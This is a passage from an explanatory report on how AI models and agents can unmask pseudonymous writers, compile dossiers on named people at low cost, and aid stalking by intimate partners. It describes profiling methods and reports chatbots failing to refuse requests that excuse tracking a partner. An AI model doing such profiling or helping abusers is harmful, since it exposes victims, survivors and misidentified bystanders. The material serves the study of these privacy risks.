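Kimi K3 and two other models correctly named 15% to 28% of the speakers from memory. When it could search, Kimi K3 included the right name in a query before any result had shown it in 22% of interviews, which suggests that it was checking a guess it had already made. In another 19%, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li ran the model again without search, it still identified 81% of the people it had apparently recognised, but only 25% of those it had found through search.

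For everyone else, the hard part was getting the right person to appear in the search results, which no configuration did in more than 53% of interviews. When the right person did appear, the models named them 91% of the time. In most of the other cases, they named a specific wrong person.

Professors were the easiest to identify. Averaged across the configurations, confident answers were correct for 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all indexed online and together may fit only one person, whereas dozens of people can share a film credit.

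### Why removing names is not enough

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs often use software to mask the names of people, places and companies. Wen and Li tested this masking on 143 of their interviews, in all of which at least one model had already identified the speaker. They also tried stronger changes and measured the average accuracy of 12 configurations.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
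|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove phrases that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Before masking, at least one model had identified the speaker in 506 of the 822 interviews. Among interviews that models had already solved, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the speakers after masking, according to the paper. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so either the other models identified nobody it had missed or the combined figure should be higher.

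Masking fails because much of the identifying information is in ordinary words. "I ran the programme for six years before it moved to the coast" contains no name, but together with a job title it may fit only one person. Adding false facts didn't always help, because some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fit the remaining facts. Models told to protect privacy named fewer people, but often still found the names.

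False facts also make the text less useful to honest readers. A researcher studying how nurses use AI can't do much with interviews that describe some of the nurses as pharmacists.

### What writing style adds

Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. Stylometry measures habits such as sentence length, punctuation and word choice, and compares them across texts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave such measurements to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and asked it who had written news articles.

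The method was much better at checking whether a suspected author wrote a text than at identifying an author without a suspect. When the researchers named a suspect and supplied 500 of that person's articles, the system scored 0.827 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall. With ten articles, it scored 0.674. Without a suspect, its first choice was right only 7.8% of the time, even with a database of possible authors and their work. A former partner or an employer often has a suspect and a long record of that person's messages, although people write differently in messages than in news articles.

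Newer models can name some authors without a suspect, a database or a web search. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person from a single review 55% of the time. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested people and models on short scientific texts by experts in closely related fields. Human researchers chose the right author 11% of the time, and language models did so 42% of the time.

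On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of new comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for people who had not posted there at all. A username can lead to years of other posts, even though it is not a real name. If a comment leads to the username 69% of the time, and an agent gets from the account to a name 25% of the time, as in the career-advice test, both steps would succeed about 17% of the time. These rates come from different groups of people, so 17% is only a rough estimate.

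Much of this ability depends on whether the person's writing was in the model's training data. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer from the name alone. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported a similar pattern in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 unpublished words, but could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names.

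The test has also worked on people who aren't famous. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that it identified one of the publication's writers. *claude knows who you are* reports the same result for its blogger, who claims to be among the most minor of internet personalities. Both tests used at least some published text, which may have been in the model's training data.

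Even a wrong answer can help a stalker by showing which social circle to search. When Piper tested the model on a friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two of the friend's close friends instead.

A text's subject also gives clues to its author, so it is hard to tell how much of this depends on style. Desai and colleagues tried to separate style from subject using 34 new research papers. Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. A full paper contains more facts as well as more style, so the test shows only that a broad topic is usually not enough to identify an author. The models' explanations don't reliably show how much they relied on style. Most of the factual claims were true, but Piper found some of the reasoning absurd even when the name was right.

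Paraphrasing a text with another model removes some of the evidence of who wrote it. It cut Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews. It protected well-known writers less. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, Opus 5.5 still attributed 27 or 28 correctly after paraphrasing. In Zhang and Zhang's test, ordinary paraphrasing lowered the score for a suspected author only from 0.827 to 0.762, but rewriting that targeted the identifying features lowered it to 0.561.

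A match in style can also be faked. Opus 5.5 wrote Reddit comments imitating particular users, then tried to identify who had written them. Among users it was very familiar with and could recognise from their real comments, it attributed at least one fake to the imitated user in 45% of cases. Someone could use such fakes to make an innocent person look like the author of a threat.

### How far the results apply to private individuals

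Many of the people in these tests had made themselves easy to find. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the people in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves to the public. Wen and Li therefore warn against treating their figures as the risk for the whole population. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, but argue that there is no reason to expect a well-calibrated system to make more wrong guesses about ordinary users.

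That argument is plausible, but precision could still fall. If the system still matched 76 people in 1,000 wrongly but identified only 200 correctly instead of 680, precision would drop from 90% to 72%.

Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, with scientists, creative professionals and other workers. They found 43 matches that held up when they repeated the search, or 3.4%, far below the 48% in their synthetic interviews. But they used a smaller model and counted only names that came up repeatedly, so stronger agents might find more. The case of the ICML reviewers is better evidence that people who never volunteered for a test are at risk, although the reviewers also belong to a profession whose members publish under their own names.

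The synthetic interviews may also reveal more than real ones. Wen and Li reply that 30 human judges could not tell the two apart, with 49% of judgments correct, but this shows only that the synthetic interviews sound natural. The model that wrote them was told to include as many of the person's details as it naturally could, whereas someone trying to stay anonymous would try to leave them out. About half of the collected facts made it into the text.

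Another objection is that when researchers split one Reddit account to create a pair, its writer wasn't trying to keep the halves apart, while someone with a secret second account may avoid their usual subjects and change their tone. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their methods worked in several quite different tests. The year's gap also removed shared news and passing events as clues. However, none of the tests involved people who were actively hiding, so they provide little evidence of how well a careful person can keep two accounts apart.

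Finally, the models may simply remember people from their training data. Lermen and colleagues doubt that memory explains their results, partly because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. Desai and colleagues later weakened that argument by finding that longer reasoning also helps a model recall people who are only slightly familiar to it. Without web search, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated as a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest.

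Lermen and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that a person whom a model identifies from memory has still lost their anonymity. Memory does change who is at risk, since it exposes people who have written a lot in public, while search can also find people whose details appear on somebody else's page. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future searches, but it does not remove them from models already trained on them.

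## Assembling a full profile of a named person

If a face search or a pseudonymous account leads a searcher to a name, the searcher can then find out where the person lives, who their relatives are, whom they have dated and what they would prefer to keep quiet. The result is a dossier, a profile of one person compiled from many sources. Private investigators have long produced dossiers for clients who could pay for several hours of work, and agents can now do much of the same research for the price of a meal.

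To profile a named person, an agent must find pages that mention the name, decide which are about the right person, choose between conflicting facts, and draw conclusions that no page states. Lin, Pi and colleagues built a system that profiles people who have consented. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, they stress that a usable dossier depends on merging aliases and duplicates and reducing contradictions, as well as on search.

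### Telling namesakes apart

Suppose that 200 people in a country share the target's name, and a local newspaper mentions one of them. If the agent knows nothing else, the chance that the article is about the target is one in 200. Each further detail that fits the target rules out some of the other namesakes. If all 200 were equally likely at the start, the chance becomes

chance that the page is about the target = 1 / (1 + m)

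where m is the expected number of other namesakes who also fit. Say the article names a town where the target once lived, and one namesake in 100 has a link to that town by coincidence. Then m is 199/100, or about 2, and the chance is still only one in three. If the article also gives the target's profession, which one namesake in 50 shares, m falls to 0.04 and the chance rises to 96%.

If only three people share a name, a matching town alone would give a 98% chance that a record belongs to the right person. But rare names run in families, and a father and son with the same name may also share a town and a trade, so details that usually distinguish strangers may not tell them apart.

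*Profiling for Pennies* presents an agent called IcebergExplorer, which starts with a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. It repeats both facts to its language model at every step so that later searches don't drift towards somebody else. The model scores each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and the agent opens only the promising ones. It then checks the opened pages more strictly and discards any it isn't confident are about the target. After each round, it looks for gaps in the profile and searches again, for up to five rounds.

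### Relatives and other people who post

Someone who posts almost nothing may still appear in posts by relatives, employers or clubs. A family announcement can list siblings and the towns where they live, and a university newsletter can give a prizewinner's course and photograph. An agent that identifies one relative can search for that relative too and look for mentions of the target.

*Profiling for Pennies* also tested IcebergExplorer on 30 volunteers, and 75% of them found information published without their consent. All of them said the information was out of their control. In a separate test on researchers, much of the information came from university and academic websites.

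Each relative an agent looks up is another person it could misidentify, especially if the surname is common. The relatives also end up in the dossier, though nobody set out to investigate them. A volunteer in an experiment can consent to a search for information about themselves, but not on behalf of a brother or a former partner.

### When sources disagree

IcebergExplorer compares each new piece of evidence with the existing profile. It then adds a fact, replaces an old fact with a newer or more detailed one, or deletes a fact that the evidence refutes.

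Many records that seem to conflict are correct for different years, such as the old and new addresses of a person who has moved. The agent needs dates to tell them apart, and many pages have none. A new city and a new employer can also mean that the record belongs to a namesake. The agent will merge two people into one if it treats every conflict as a change in the person's life, but it will discard years of the target's history if it always assumes a namesake.

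When sources disagree about a person, a dossier that keeps both versions, with their dates and sources, gives a reader some chance of noticing the conflict. If the agent keeps only one version, the reader can't tell that the sources disagreed.

### Facts that no page states

*Profiling for Pennies* divides what an agent can learn about a person into three tiers, according to how much reasoning each takes.

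| Tier | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiable information | A page states it | An email address on a staff page |
| Contextually inferred information | One page implies it | An approximate age, from a memory of a television series |
| Aggregated mosaic information | Several sources imply it together | A daily routine, from a workplace on one site and gym visits on another |

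The researchers asked 60 other people how invasive they would find each tier in six situations, such as dating or communication between neighbours. The participants rated the mosaic tier as the most invasive, but they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who systematically studies public information invades anyone's privacy. People may object to what the stranger learns but struggle to say which step was wrong, since each page was public.

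The agent used the times and places of one volunteer's ordinary leisure posts to work out a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed that the conclusions were right, and was shocked because no single source contained them.

Inferences should be less reliable on average than stated facts. If an inference rests on four facts that are each 93% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 75% of the time (0.93⁴). Repeated evidence sometimes makes up for this. For example, 50 posts from the same place on Saturdays support an inference even if a few of the dates are wrong.

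### How accurate the cheap profiles were

The main test in *Profiling for Pennies* used 30 first authors of papers at a computer science conference, all of whom had agreed to take part. Between them, two annotators checked every fact against its source. About 30% of the sample went to both annotators, who agreed on more than 95% of it. In another test, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked what the agent had found about them.

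| Searcher | People profiled | Who checked | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Researchers | Annotators | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | Researchers | Annotators | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | Researchers | Annotators | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | The volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |
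| Three doctoral students | Researchers | Annotators | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's main result is that an agent can build a profile more than 90% accurate in under ten minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The cost figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes, and the faster runs used other models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current agent could probably achieve all three figures in one run.

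GPT-4.1 scored 79% with the annotators and 92% with the volunteers, a gap that is harder to explain. The volunteers knew the facts of their own lives, whereas the annotators needed a source that clearly tied each claim to the target. The annotators may therefore have rejected some true claims, or the volunteers may have accepted some vague ones. The two groups of people also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

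The "human experts" in the comparison were computer science doctoral students, not professional investigators. They found fewer facts than the agent but made no mistakes. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, about seven of its 96 facts were wrong.

Most of the facts concerned achievements and online accounts, so the profiles were also less intrusive than the number of facts suggests. The 60 people in the survey rated achievements 3.1 out of 7 for sensitivity, compared with 6.9 for location and 7.0 for health and finances. The agent found hardly any facts about health or finances. Averaged over four models, 97% of its facts about achievements were right, compared with 94% for relationships and 87% for location. Only 52% of its claims about personality, values and beliefs were right. The paper acknowledges that researchers are easier to profile than most people.

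Even a mild profile can be useful to a fraudster. The researchers had a model write job suggestions, product recommendations and headlines for each volunteer, half using the profile and half with no information about the person. The volunteers then picked the ones they found most attractive, relevant or persuasive, and 87% to 90% of their choices were based on the profile. The defences the researchers tried against the agent had almost no effect.

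### Dossiers on about 140 volunteers

A more recent experiment went much further into people's private lives. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier from sources anyone can query online, and asked volunteers to judge the result. The team, from ETH Zurich and the research organisations Cedar Research and METR, has not released the agent.

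The agent started with a name and enough extra information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. According to Antipov, it used social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. "Sources that anyone can query" therefore include information that no one chose to make public. Some of what the agent found may have been available only because a company's customer data had leaked.

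Antipov reports that the researchers compiled dossiers on about 140 people, of whom 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The 89 respondents rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

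For about 80% of the volunteers, the agent found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. The agent sometimes uncovered home addresses, evidence of affairs, and relatives whom the volunteer had never mentioned in public. It also linked some volunteers to their anonymous accounts. One volunteer, whose address the agent had worked out from an indirect clue, said, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". Some of the surprises came from old posts or from what relatives and friends had put online. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers thought the information could do serious harm.

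爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account whose title means roughly "AI can now dox anyone", describes one volunteer who had planted false details online beforehand to mislead the agent. The agent noticed that the details didn't fit the rest of the evidence and described them in its dossier as deliberate mild obfuscation. The only detail that had any effect was an invented girlfriend, which made the agent spend about 5% more on checking. This was a single trial, but the result makes sense because the agent could weigh a few false facts against years of consistent true ones.

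More than a third of the people profiled did not complete the questionnaire, so the average rating would be too high if those with poor dossiers were more likely to drop out. The 30-hour figure is a guess by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living. But the volunteers, unlike an outside checker, could judge whether a finding was both true and something they had believed to be private.

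In the questionnaire, 42% said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said that they should usually help.

### The comparison with private investigators

Paleka and colleagues also compared the agent with three experienced private investigators. The agent and the investigators had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, such as questions about their family ties, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

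| Searcher | Cost per person | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours each | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The costs and scores are from Antipov. They agree with the paper's abstract, which reports that the agent matches the investigators at an 18th of the cost ($284/$16 is 17.75). $16 would pay for about 13 minutes of work by one of the investigators.

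The cost per correct answer is calculated on the assumption that the 88 questions were spread evenly over the seven people, or about 12.6 each. The agent's correct answers become more expensive as the easy ones run out. Raising the budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per person, at nearly $19 each, which is still less than half what the investigators' answers cost. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

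The test favoured the agent because the investigators couldn't interview anyone, visit any places or use some offline sources. A five-minute phone call to a neighbour might answer a question that hours of searching doesn't. The test also included only seven people, so one unusually private volunteer could have moved the scores by several percentage points. The gap between 55% and 78% is probably too wide to be due to chance, but another seven people might well have produced a 10-fold or 30-fold saving instead of an 18-fold one.

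The prices also cover different things. An investigator's fee includes a salary, insurance and the risk of being sued, while the agent's $16 leaves out the researchers' work in building it. A company selling the service would charge more than $16, though competition would push the price back towards the cost of running the model.

A score of 78% also means that about 19 questions were not answered correctly, and it doesn't show how many of those were answered wrongly and how many were left blank. A good investigator tells the client when they can't find something. An agent that instead guesses a plausible name may do more harm than one that finds less.

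### How one wrong link spreads

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. According to Antipov, a detailed check of the dossiers on 20 of them found that only about 3% of the claims were false, and nobody could confirm or refute another 2%. Both figures can be right because the dossiers were long. If 3% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵), and a 12,800-word dossier has room for more than 115 claims.

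Some errors were harmless, as when the agent identified a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat as the profile of a volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such a charge could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements the researchers had people assess could have caused serious harm.

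At these rates, a dossier of 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, one of them seriously harmful. The reader has no way of knowing which one it is, and as 爱范儿 points out, people believe a false statement more readily when it sits in a long report full of true ones.

The cat's profile also shows how a single wrong link can produce several false facts. If an agent mistakes a stranger with the right surname for the target's sister, it may look for her friends, home town and photographs, and use them to fill gaps in the target's own history. These details can all be true of the stranger but false of the target's family.

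IcebergExplorer's design makes this kind of spread possible. When the agent checks whether a page is about the target, it compares the page with the two starting facts and everything already in the profile. After it accepts one page about a namesake, other pages about the namesake match the profile better, so the agent is more likely to accept them. It also feeds its own inferences from one round into the next, so one guess can become evidence for another. Comparing new pages only with the starting facts would prevent this, but the agent would then miss many correct pages that mention, say, a later employer but not the original one.

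An agent could limit the damage by recording which link each fact depends on. If a person or a later check rejects the link to the sister, the agent can remove every fact that depends on it. Without such a record, someone has to check the dossier line by line, and by then another system may have copied parts of it.

### What a mistake does to a bystander

Accuracy scores from experiments on volunteers don't cover the worst kind of error, which is identifying the wrong person. The researchers knew whom they were investigating and measured whether the facts were true of that person. A searcher who starts with a face or an anonymous post may get the name wrong. A better agent makes this mistake more dangerous, because it gives a harassing group the correct address, workplace and relatives of the person they misidentified.

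A bystander wrongly accused of writing a post may gain little by denying it, because the real author would probably deny it too. The bystander may be able to show they were elsewhere on a certain day, but few people can prove they have never used a particular account. If someone publishes the dossier, other agents may treat it as a source, and each copy then looks like further confirmation.

Mistakes made in private are less frightening but harder to discover. Suppose a landlord's AI agent attributes a namesake's eviction to someone applying for a flat. The applicant is refused and never learns why. American law generally requires landlords and employers who reject someone because of a background-check company's report to tell that person, who then has a chance to correct it. A landlord who runs an agent may not have that duty, since no outside company supplied a report. European law gives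 people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they can use it only if they know the data exists.

### Who becomes worth investigating

Investigating 10,000 people would cost $2.84 million with human investigators at $284 each, $160,000 with an agent at $16 each, or $700,000 with the more thorough version of the agent at $70 each. The investigators would also need about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person, whereas many copies of an agent can run at once.

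The fall in price matters little to someone who already had a strong reason to investigate. A company fighting a large lawsuit would pay $284, or many times that, to learn about a hostile witness. The people newly at risk are those whose profiles are worth between $16 and $284 to somebody. A fraudster who succeeds with one target in 100 has to take at least $28,400 from each victim to cover the cost of investigators. Using agents lowers that to $1,600, an amount far more people have.

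Employers could investigate every applicant instead of only the last two candidates for a senior post. A government or a company could investigate everyone who signed a petition against it. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech as well as their privacy. People who expect signing a petition to lead to a dossier on them may not sign, even if nobody ever compiles one.

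Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup* on Outlit, a start-up whose agents constantly watch the customers of companies that sell to other businesses and compile detailed dossiers on them. Outlit expects that every company will soon assign an agent to each of its customers, something a sales department would never have paid an investigator to do.

Cheap investigations also have good uses. *Profiling for Pennies* used its profiles to help volunteers ask websites to erase personal information, and got some original pages and their copies removed. Many people who would not have paid an investigator $284 to find out what a stranger could learn about them might pay $16.

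The searcher still needs as much time to read each dossier, however. Ten thousand dossiers of 12,800 words come to 128 million words, which would take one person more than four years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute. Anyone who orders that many will have another model summarise or score them, and will look closely at only a few. If each dossier had 300 claims and the same error rates as the volunteers' dossiers, the 10,000 would contain about 90,000 false statements, about 11,700 of them seriously harmful. Most of those errors would affect a score or a decision without a person having read them.

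## Stalking and surveillance by intimate partners

Unlike a fraudster, who can choose among thousands of targets, a stalker usually wants one person. That person is often a current or former partner, in which case the stalker already has things a web search can't supply, such as a shared phone plan, a remembered password and years of knowing the person's habits. Most research on how abusive partners use technology predates AI agents, but it still shows what these abusers already have, and so where an agent could make a difference.

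### How common stalking is

In the United States, 22.5% of women, or 28.8 million, have been stalked during their lives, according to a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) survey reported in VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025). The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Justice Department, asks about a single year and gets much lower figures. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) cites an older survey of women in the EU.

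| Survey | People covered | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 2023/2024 | US women | Lifetime | A pattern of unwanted harassing or threatening behaviour that causes fear or concern for safety | 22.5% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2019 | US residents aged 16 or older | One year | Repeated unwanted contact or behaviour that causes fear or substantial distress, or would do so in a reasonable person | 1.3% |
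| EU survey, 2014 | Women in the EU | Since age 15 | Stalking by email, text message or the internet | 5% |

The 1.3% represents about 3.4 million people, compared with 3.8 million (1.5%) in 2016. The CDC's figure can't show a trend because the agency significantly changed its questions and methods for the latest survey, according to its *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions*.

Former partners stalked 21% of the victims in the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey for 2016, and current partners stalked 7%, so partners stalked at most 28% of victims. The CDC's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking* found that current or former partners were the most common stalkers of women. Both findings can be true because partners can be the largest group without being the majority, and the CDC's finding covers only women.

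The share of stalking that involves technology depends heavily on the definition. The bureau's category includes unwanted phone calls and text messages, as well as electronic tracking and social media monitoring, so it covers a stalker who only phones the victim. The EU survey used a narrower definition. It found that 18% of women had experienced stalking of any kind, so the 5% who had experienced cyberstalking were a little over a quarter of them. None of these figures shows how many stalkers looked for an address online.

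### What abusive partners already have

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes how abusers in New York used technology against their partners. The researchers ran 11 focus groups with 39 women who had survived partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, who had together helped hundreds of survivors.

The typical abuser in these accounts was a "UI-bound adversary", the researchers' term for someone who logs in to the victim's device or account and uses its ordinary screens and menus. Most security systems try to keep out strangers who lack the password, but an abusive partner may know it, or may have bought the phone and pay the bill.

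| What participants described | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Tracking the victim through location services | 47 |
| Obtaining passwords that the victim had shared when the relationship was good | 28 |
| Controlling the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan | 27 |
| Getting into accounts by using personal knowledge of the victim | 26 |
| Buying the victim's phone | 20 |
| Suspected spyware | 15 |
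| Confirmed spyware | 3 |

These counts show how often a subject came up, not how common it is among abusers. All the survivors were women who had sought help at the city's support centres, and all but one no longer lived with the abuser. Even so, abusers clearly relied more on access they already had than on specialised software.

Ordinary apps can also do much of what spyware does. For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues searched the web and app stores as an abuser might, and found hundreds of apps that could monitor a partner. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps with a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone. The antivirus and anti-spyware programs they tested failed to identify the dual-use apps as a threat. In *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022),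 Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues note that mainstream app stores carry such apps because people also use them for things like locating their children.

Abusers also learn from one another. For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020), Tseng, Bellini and colleagues collected more than 200,000 posts from five public English-language forums. Two of the forums were almost entirely spam for spyware products. The other three were for people dealing with infidelity. The researchers read a random sample of 750 threads from those three and found 370 about using technology to invade a partner's privacy.

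In about a third of those 370 threads, someone asked a fairly harmless question, often in distress about a suspected affair, and other users urged them to start spying or to spy more intrusively. In a handful of threads, users instead talked the person out of it, for example by pointing out that spying destroys the trust a couple needs to recover.

Most of the methods on the forums relied on physical access, shared accounts or pressure on the partner. Users also recommended people-search and phone-lookup sites and, usually as an expensive last resort, private investigators. These two methods required none of those things, and an agent could replace them most easily. The lookup sites were technically simple, but several users described using an address or phone number they found there to confront a partner or suspected lover.

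### How clinics help survivors

A survivor who suspects surveillance often can't tell how their information is getting out. *Is my phone hacked?*, by Freed, Havron and colleagues, analyses a field study of computer-security clinics that try to find out. At these clinics, a trained technologist meets the survivor in person, listens to their concerns, and checks their devices and accounts for ways the abuser could be watching.

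An abuser who suddenly loses access may realise that the survivor has sought help, and may turn violent. The consultant and the survivor therefore have to decide which leaks to close, and when, as part of a wider safety plan. Sometimes the survivor is safer leaving a known leak open until they have moved out.

Generic security advice, including advice from a chatbot, is risky for people whose partners are monitoring them. Changing a password is sound advice against a thief, for example, but it could endanger someone who lives with the person they are locking out. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluates chatbots' answers to questions about this kind of abuse, and *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examines the problem of unsafe advice across several kinds of online support.

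Survivors also need evidence. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) tests whether a phone can detect both who is using it and what that person is doing, for owners who suspect a partner of accessing it but have no record. The feasibility study covers only access to the phone. If an abuser used their own computer to search for the survivor, the search would leave no trace on the survivor's phone.

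### Where a search agent would add most

Agents may add little to the power of an abuser who lives with the victim. Most of the new risk may fall instead on survivors who have moved or changed their names, and on people whose stalker is a stranger or an acquaintance. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' experience with technology into three phases, which help in testing this idea. The last column below is based on reasoning, not measurement.

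| Phase | What the abuser usually has | What a search agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical control | A shared home, devices and accounts | Little about the victim's whereabouts |
| Escape | Some remaining access, and knowledge of the victim's friends and routines | Information about people who might take the victim in |
| Life apart | Photographs, old messages, birth date and relatives' names, but less live access | A new address, workplace or name |

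While a couple lives together, the abuser knows the address and can often see the partner's location on a map. Once the survivor has moved and replaced the phone, the new address may be the one fact the abuser lacks, and AI search agents are good at finding addresses.

Former partners also know more about the victim than most searchers would. They usually know the victim's full date of birth, which rules out almost everyone else with the same name if a record includes it. Freed and colleagues reported that some abusers save all of a victim's contacts so they can trace the victim through friends and family after a change of name or number. Others watch the pages of mutual friends, who may not know about the abuse. An agent could check on far more of these friends and relatives than one person could, and do so more often.

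Changing a name removes the most useful search term, but a survivor's face, relatives, profession and writing style stay the same. A former partner probably has many photographs and years of messages to compare with whatever an agent finds. Even after a careful move, the survivor depends on other people's discretion, because a new employer's team photo or a cousin's wedding album can reveal the new location.

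Persistence may matter more than skill in finding a victim who has moved. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each month there is a 2% chance that someone's post will reveal the victim's new address. An abuser who searches for one month has a 2% chance of finding it, but one who keeps searching for two years has a 38% chance (1 − 0.98²⁴). Few people would repeat a tedious search 24 times, but an agent can do so on a schedule.

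A stranger knows much less about a victim than a former partner does, so a search can help a stranger more. An acquaintance falls in between. A customer at a gym, for example, may know an employee's first name and working hours, and could follow her home without any technology. But even a determined stalker who knows a lot can lack one important fact, as Amy Boyer's killer lacked her work address until he paid for it.

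At least 72% of the victims in the 2016 survey did not report a partner as their stalker, so this second group is large. But not all of them are newly at risk, because many of their stalkers were neighbours, colleagues or relatives who already knew where to find them.

### The case that agents help any abuser

The opposing view is that agents help abusers of every kind because they remove the need for effort and skill. The forums that Tseng and colleagues studied support part of this argument. Many users needed help to do what they wanted, so they described their situation to strangers and waited for instructions. An agent would not need those instructions, and its user would avoid both the embarrassment of asking and the chance that somebody would tell them to stop.

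Cost has also kept some partners from searching. At the prices in Paleka and colleagues' test, a suspicious spouse who would never pay an investigator $284 might impulsively spend $16 on an agent. A search that takes minutes instead of a week also gives people less time to calm down before they act.

Many users of the forums also wanted to identify a suspected lover and find that person's name, address or car registration. The first view tends to overlook these targets. A suspected lover may never have met the abuser, has had no reason to hide, and may not be having an affair. An abuser who lives with the victim already knows the victim's address, but could still use an agent against a colleague, a friend or a support worker.

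Someone who lives with an abuser may have secrets that matter as much as an address, such as a pseudonymous forum post asking for advice or a search for a new flat. An abusive partner who finds the post already has a possible author in mind, plenty of that person's writing to compare it with, and a good idea of which details to check. The partner may not need an agent to recognise a post that mentions two children, a recent operation and a broken door, but an agent could find that post among millions of others.

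The first view is therefore right about location but otherwise too narrow. Agents probably increase physical danger most for survivors who have moved, because an abuser who learns the new address can go there. For people still living with an abuser, the larger new risk is that the abuser will find out whom they have confided in or that they plan to leave.

How much AI agents contribute to stalking by intimate partners will depend partly on whether AI systems treat abuse by a partner as seriously as abuse by a stranger. In December 2025, Lyu and colleagues asked six chatbots for short messages that justified digital abuse, including tracking someone without consent. Four refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them, so the researchers gave those two systems pairs of requests that differed only in the victim's relationship to the user. ChatGPT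 failed to refuse 4.4 times as often, and Claude 10.8 times as often, when the victim was a wife or girlfriend instead of a stranger or someone the user barely knew.

Those ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because the researchers chose many of the pairs from the kinds of request that had already succeeded. Claude had complied with only 3.4% of the original set, or 0.7% excluding answers that came with a warning. The systems have also changed since then, and a message that excuses tracking is different from help with tracking someone. Still, the test suggests that the word "wife" can make a harmful request look like an ordinary domestic matter.

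### Personal agents on a phone that a partner controls

A personal agent connected to the victim's own email, calendar, files and accounts creates a different risk from an agent that searches for the victim from outside, because anyone who can use the victim's phone may also be able to question the agent. The earlier studies described here measured partners' access to phones and accounts, not to agents, so what follows is inferred from them.

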